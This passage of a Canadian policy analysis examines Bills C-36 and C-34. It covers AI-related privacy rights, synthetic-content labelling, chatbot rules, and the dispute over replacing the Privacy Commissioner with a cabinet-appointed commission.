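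The gap would be larger if the system were biased. The bank's information might be accurate, but the software might still give lower scores to people from certain neighbourhoods, mostly affecting one racial group. An explanation might tell the woman that her address counted against her, but not how the software treated thousands of other applicants. AIDA would have required the people responsible for the system to look for biased results and reduce them, if the regulations classed credit scoring as high-impact. An EU-style risk tier would do something similar. WeirFoulds' *Bill C-36 and the Future of Canada's Federal Private Sector Privacy Law* notes that C-36 has no equivalent. The bill would help individuals question decisions about themselves, but they would have to discover wider problems on their own.

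### The other rights in C-36

OpenMedia's *Fix Bill C-36* (2026), a letter the group asked supporters to send to their MPs, welcomed the bill's recognition of privacy as a fundamental right and its stronger rights to consent and deletion. It objected mainly to the choice of regulator.

The fundamental right may matter less than it sounds, because it appears in the bill's purpose clause and, as Geist (2026) notes in *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back*, must still be balanced against other interests. He welcomes the right to deletion but considers it largely carried over from C-11 and C-27. One of the newer parts is a definition of personal information that includes what a company infers about someone. This matters for AI, which can infer things that people never disclosed.

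C-36 also makes express consent the default, which looks close to what OpenMedia wanted for training data, but exceptions weaken this requirement. A company could use personal information without consent for internal research, analysis and development if it de-identified the information first, and Osler says this could cover machine learning. De-identified information no longer identifies a person directly, but someone might still be able to work out who it is about. The law would not cover anonymized information, which is meant to make that impossible.

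Another exception would let companies collect, use and share personal information where they had a "legitimate interest." The interest would have to outweigh any foreseeable harm to the person, and the company would first have to complete a privacy assessment. A company could therefore train AI on some of its customers' data without asking them, which OpenMedia's proposal would forbid.

Under C-36, companies could not rely on the legitimate interest exception, or a similar one for ordinary business activities, to use personal data to influence a person's behaviour or decisions. Gowling WLG interprets this as requiring express consent for targeted advertising or personalized pricing. The limit partly addresses OpenMedia's concern about manipulation, but a person could still agree to such uses, whereas OpenMedia wanted to ban clearly manipulative behaviour altogether.

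C-36 deals only with personal information, so it would not settle the copyright part of OpenMedia's proposal. An artist whose paintings were included in a training set would gain nothing from the bill unless the data also revealed something about the artist.

### Labels, chatbots and deepfakes in C-34

C-34 would require social media services to label "synthetic content," but only as far as is reasonable. McCarthy Tétrault's *Bill C-34* (2026) explains that the term covers artificial images, video or sound that people could reasonably mistake for the real thing. Regulations would set further criteria, according to Blakes' *Canada's Digital Safety Act*, and platforms would also have to label posts they believed bots had amplified.

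OpenMedia also wanted labels on text and watermarks in the content itself, which C-34 does not require. C-34 places the labelling duty on the platform where people see the content, not on the company whose AI made it. A platform can label only the AI content it recognizes, and an invisible watermark added by the developer would make that content easier to recognize. The government could still go further after its 2026 consultation on transparency.

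The bill comes closest to OpenMedia's ex-ante bans in its rules for chatbots. According to the law firm Torkin Manes, chatbots could not pretend to be human, impersonate licensed professionals, manipulate users into emotional dependence, or encourage self-harm or suicide. These limits would apply before anyone had come to harm. But they would cover only chatbots that had many users or posed a significant risk, not other AI systems such as the bank's scoring software.

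On deepfakes, C-34 would meet the most urgent part of OpenMedia's request. Social media services would have to take down intimate images shared without consent, including AI-generated ones, within 24 hours of someone flagging them. This rule would not cover other deepfakes, such as OpenMedia's example of fake videos in which Carney appeared to promote dubious investments. C-34 might lead a platform to label those videos, but it would not give Carney the right to removal that OpenMedia proposed.

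OpenMedia also saw a risk to privacy and free expression in C-34 itself. The bill would require platforms to publish safety plans, and the cheapest way to make users safe may be to restrict what they say or collect more data about them. According to *OpenMedia to CHPC* (Schuler, 2026), Hatfield asked MPs on the House heritage committee on 17 November to make companies assess how their safety measures would affect users' rights. He also asked them to drop the bill's age limits for social media, which could force people to show identification or have their faces scanned.

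By 5 December the committee had one day of public testimony left and was due to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The minister responsible, Marc Miller, said he was open to changes, but the Liberals now have a majority, so the opposition cannot force any through.

### When the new rights would apply

The main parts of C-36, including the new privacy rights, cannot take effect until C-34 has become law and the government has set up the new regulator. That regulator would then take over private-sector privacy. Geist (2026), in *New Rights, New Powers, Long Delays*, counts seven steps in all and expects no substantive privacy reform, including the rules on automated decisions, until 2030 or later.

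Geist allows about a year for Parliament to pass the bill, 18 months for the regulations needed to establish the regulator, and at least two more years for the regulator to gain the expertise to handle privacy. Officials have said that setting it up will likely take 12 to 18 months. The two-year period is Geist's own estimate, and the bill does not require the government to wait that long. Once the regulator has its privacy mandate, cabinet could bring the new law into force by order. Some rights, such as the right to move personal data from one company to another, would then need further regulations, but Geist does not include the right to an explanation among them.

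Even so, that right seems unlikely to take effect in 2027, although Geist thinks a separate privacy bill enforced by the existing Privacy Commissioner could have been operating within about a year. Until the new law takes effect, PIPEDA still applies, and the woman in the example would have to find the mistaken debt herself.

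## The dispute over an independent regulator

OpenMedia objects to C-36's choice of regulator because the bill would move oversight of private-sector privacy from the Privacy Commissioner, who answers to Parliament, to a commission whose members cabinet would choose. AIDA had a similar problem because it would have left enforcement to the industry minister.

### AIDA's regulator inside the department

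Under AIDA, the minister could have ordered a company to provide records, undergo an audit or fix a problem. If a high-impact system posed a serious risk of imminent harm, the minister could have ordered the company to stop using it. The minister could also have named a senior department official as AI and Data Commissioner and delegated most of these powers to that person, who would still have worked for the minister.

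Critics called this a conflict of interest, because the same department promoted Canadian industry, including AI companies. For example, if the department had funded a company whose hiring software turned out to reject disabled applicants, the minister would have had to decide whether to act against that company. Champagne's 2023 amendments would have strengthened and clarified the commissioner's role.

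Besides proposing amendments to AIDA, OpenMedia campaigned for stronger privacy protections in C-27, and nearly 4,000 people contacted their MPs, according to its campaign page. When OpenMedia advised Solomon on the AI strategy in November 2025, none of its four recommendations on governance called for a new regulator. By August 2026 it was arguing that stronger rights "on paper mean little" without an independent watchdog. The change in emphasis is probably a response to C-36, which in June 2026 became the first government bill to propose removing the Privacy Commissioner from private-sector privacy. Before then, OpenMedia had less reason to defend the office.

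### How the new regulator would work

Two bills would create the regulator. C-34 would set up a Digital Safety Commission to enforce the online safety rules. C-36 would rename it the Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission and add privacy to its work (Fasken, 2026). Cabinet would appoint the commission's five full-time members and designate one of them, other than the chair, as Privacy and Consumer Data Commissioner (the "data commissioner" below). The existing Privacy Commissioner would keep responsibility only for the Privacy Act, which covers personal information held by the federal government.

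Take the woman whose bank refused her a loan because of someone else's debt. If the bank ignored her request to correct the mistake, her complaint could go through these steps, based on Gowling WLG's account of the bill:

1. The data commissioner investigates, with powers to summon witnesses, collect evidence and enter the bank's premises. A privacy division, consisting of the data commissioner and at least one other member, can try to settle the dispute through mediation.
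2. If the data commissioner finds that the bank broke the law, the two can sign a compliance agreement. Otherwise the data commissioner can issue a notice of contravention, with a proposed order and penalty.
3. Either the bank or the woman can ask the commission to review the decision. The commission can make binding orders and impose penalties.
4. The case can then go to the Federal Court on appeal.
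5. Once there is a finding that the bank broke the law, she has two years to sue for damages.

Under House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-36* (2026), the commission could assign a review to some of its members, but not to the data commissioner or the privacy division. Geist's *Canada’s Digital Super-Regulator*, posted the day Solomon tabled the bill, described that division as the tribunal that would review decisions and impose penalties. The division's main job, besides mediation, would instead be to approve industry codes of practice and certification programs. Still, colleagues on a five-member body would review the data commissioner's decisions, a weaker separation than C-27's tribunal would have provided.

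The commission could impose penalties of up to $10 million or 3% of a company's global revenue, whichever was greater. The most serious offences, such as knowingly disobeying a commission order, would carry fines of up to $25 million or 5% of revenue, but only after prosecution in court.

These powers settle part of the dispute over the tribunal that stalled C-27. C-36 has no separate tribunal. The government now accepts that a privacy regulator can impose penalties itself, but it has chosen a different regulator.

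C-36 also restricts how the data commissioner could start a case. Every company would need a privacy management program and would have to show it to the commission on request. The data commissioner could not use what the commission learned this way to start a complaint or an audit unless the company had wilfully disregarded recommended corrections. This might encourage companies to be open with the commission about weak practices, but the regulator could also find a problem and have to wait before investigating it.

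### "Defend the Privacy Commissioner"

OpenMedia calls C-36 "a wolf in sheep's clothing." In its campaign letter, it asks MPs to amend the bill to restore the Privacy Commissioner's authority over business and remove provisions that it believes let economic interests override privacy.

The first amendment responds to the commission's link with Solomon. OpenMedia tells supporters that the commission "reports directly" to him, although his job includes attracting foreign investment in AI. That phrase suggests more control than reporting to a minister usually involves. A Canadian agency can report to a minister who presents its annual report to Parliament and answers questions about the agency there. This does not by itself let the minister decide the agency's cases. The CRTC, the broadcasting and telecommunications regulator, reports to Parliament through a minister and makes its own decisions,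 though cabinet can give it general policy directions.

In the complaint process that Gowling WLG describes, the data commissioner, the commission or the courts make every decision. The minister's clearest power over privacy enforcement under C-36 is the narrower one of making regulations on industry codes and certification programs, including the criteria for approving them. The bill leaves cabinet to designate the minister responsible for the new privacy act, although Solomon is the obvious candidate because he introduced it.

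OpenMedia has a stronger case on appointments. Both the House and the Senate must approve the Privacy Commissioner, who reports directly to Parliament. Under C-36, cabinet would choose the commission's members and decide which of them handled privacy. If that member were absent, the chair could name a replacement for up to 90 days, or longer with cabinet's approval. A minister who could not interfere in a case could still help choose a data commissioner unlikely to cause trouble for business. The proposed regulator would therefore be more independent than AIDA's but less independent than the current Privacy Commissioner.

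OpenMedia also says that privacy enforcement would go to "a single member" of the commission. One member would lead investigations, but other members could review the results. The present system also depends on one person, the Privacy Commissioner, whose protection comes from how Parliament appoints and supervises the office. Adding members would not replace that protection if cabinet chose them all.

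The second amendment concerns section 77, which lists what the commission must consider when it uses its powers. OpenMedia objects to the section's references to trade obligations and to "economic growth, competition, and innovation." It argues that the commission would have to ask whether protecting someone's privacy might hinder business, and would then face pressure not to pursue the matter.

The bill does include economic factors, but OpenMedia's summary omits much of the list. Sections 86 and 90 set out the factors for the data commissioner and the privacy division, and Gowling WLG says the commission must weigh the same ones. The list also includes the purpose of the act, the sensitivity of the information and the best interests of children. The regulator must take into account "all relevant factors, including, if applicable," those listed. A threat to innovation would therefore not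 automatically stop an investigation, and the wording does not rank economic growth above privacy.

The list doesn't rank privacy above economic growth either. The act's purpose already balances privacy against companies' need to use personal information, so business interests could count once through the purpose and again as a separate factor. A company facing a large penalty could also argue on review that the data commissioner had given too little weight to innovation. The effect would depend on who applied the list, which makes OpenMedia's concern about appointments more important.

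### The case for and against one regulator

The government's main reason for combining the roles is that privacy and platform regulation overlap. Solomon has promised a regulator "with teeth." Experts are divided on the plan, according to Global News' *How the federal government's proposed digital regulator would work*.

Age checks involve both subjects. C-34 would keep children under 16 off a large social media service until the commission had approved the service's safety plan. According to MediaPolicy.ca, platforms could use search and posting history to confirm that most adults are old enough, but people close to 16 would need photo identification or a face scan. A single regulator could decide both how to check ages and how to protect the resulting data, without waiting for another agency.

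The commission would also be judging the privacy risks of a system it had helped design. C-34 would require it to consult the Privacy Commissioner about age verification, but Geist found that C-36 would later repeal that requirement. By then the commission would have its own privacy expertise, but it would not have to consult any outside regulator.

Most private-sector privacy issues have little to do with social media. Geist points out that the law also covers banks, airlines, insurers and retailers. The commission would have to divide its attention between the woman's complaint about her loan and harmful content, chatbots and children's accounts. He expects most of its members, including the chair, to concentrate on online content.

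Regulators can also deal with the overlap by working together. In the United Kingdom, the Information Commissioner's Office handles data protection and Ofcom handles online safety, and the two publish joint statements on subjects such as age checks. Australia's privacy and online safety regulators signed a cooperation agreement in April 2026. C-36 itself allows the new commission to make agreements and share information with the CRTC and the Commissioner of Competition. Those bodies' work also overlaps with privacy, but the government has not proposed merging them for that reason.

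OpenMedia tells MPs that "no comparable democracy" combines privacy and safety regulation this way. Geist, whose post it cites, wrote only that this was true as far as he could tell. Besides Britain and Australia, he points to the European Union, where each country must have an independent data protection authority and a separate coordinator oversees online services. Singapore comes closer to the Canadian plan, because its media regulator also acts as the data protection authority and enforces online safety codes. It disproves OpenMedia's claim only if it counts as a comparable democracy. Either way, the arrangement is unusual among the countries whose privacy laws Canada tends to compare with its own.

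The EU recognizes Canada's privacy protection for business as adequate, which lets companies transfer personal data from Europe without additional safeguards. That recognition requires an independent data protection authority, and Geist asks whether the new commission would qualify. He does not predict that Canada would lose the recognition.

Parliament could strengthen enforcement by giving the existing Privacy Commissioner the power to make orders and impose penalties. OpenMedia's best answer to Solomon is that enforcement has been weak because the office lacked strong powers, and that the office's work is respected internationally. Solomon would need to show that the new commission could use the same powers better, and the overlap with online safety supports that claim only for some cases.

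Privacy Commissioner Dufresne has been more restrained than his defenders. In the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada on Bill C-36* (2026), he called the bill "a pivotal step" and welcomed its stronger enforcement powers. He noted that it would transfer his responsibilities for business to the new commission, but he took no position on the change, so his statement shows neither agreement with it nor support for OpenMedia's campaign. He promised to give Parliament his recommendations later.

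### Policy in one department, enforcement outside it

In May 2025, OpenMedia published a joint letter asking Carney to put one department in charge of coordinating digital policy. OpenMedia now objects to a regulator linked to the minister who leads much of that policy. These positions are compatible. Coordinating policy means choosing priorities, for which ministers can answer to voters, and preparing bills. When a regulator decides whether a particular company broke the law, both the company and the person who complained need that decision made by someone with no political interest in the result.

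Canada has divided the work this way for about 25 years. Geist notes that industry ministers introduced the original privacy bill in 1998 and the later attempts to replace it, while an independent officer enforced the law. Giving Solomon's department the coordinating role would not require giving him more control over enforcement. But concentrating power in one department would make independent enforcement more important, since the same minister could be writing privacy rules and promoting the companies that had to follow them.

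OpenMedia does not oppose every digital regulator that cabinet appoints. In January 2025, Hatfield defended C-63's proposed Digital Safety Commission, whose members cabinet would also have appointed. That commission would have filled a gap in online safety, whereas C-36 would take an existing responsibility from an officer of Parliament.

### The two bills in Parliament

C-34 is further ahead. The House debated it over three days in October 2026 and sent it to the heritage committee, which planned at least 16 hours of hearings from the week of 16 November (Geist, 2026, *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*). Conservative and Bloc MPs had already called for more openness about the new regulator. Conservative MP Rachael Thomas said there were "big questions" about how much authority the regulator would have (Collins, 2026, *MPs eager to move forward on C-34*).

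Much of the debate was about timing. Jacob Mantle, another Conservative, warned that millions of people might have to prove their age before the commission was ready to exempt any platform. Emily Laidlaw of the University of Calgary advised the committee to delay the age limit until the commission could assess safety plans.

C-36 has moved more slowly. Solomon introduced the bill on 15 June, and the House rose for the summer three days later. In late August, LEGISinfo, Parliament's online record of bills, still listed first reading as the latest completed stage for C-36, *An Act to enact the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act*. OpenMedia told supporters that committee study would begin when the House returned in the fall, but MPs first had to debate the bill and approve it at second reading.

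Meanwhile, Privacy Commissioner Dufresne has continued to regulate business under PIPEDA. On 23 November he told the House ethics committee that he would consult on personalized algorithmic pricing and prepare guidance for the new year, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Privacy Commissioner of Canada appears before Standing Committee on Access to Information* (2026).

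The order of the two bills matters for OpenMedia's campaign. C-36 would transfer the Privacy Commissioner's powers, but C-34 would create the commission and provide for the appointment of its members. MPs who want Parliament to approve those members could propose the change when the heritage committee considers amendments to C-34 in the new year, but they would need Liberal votes to pass it.
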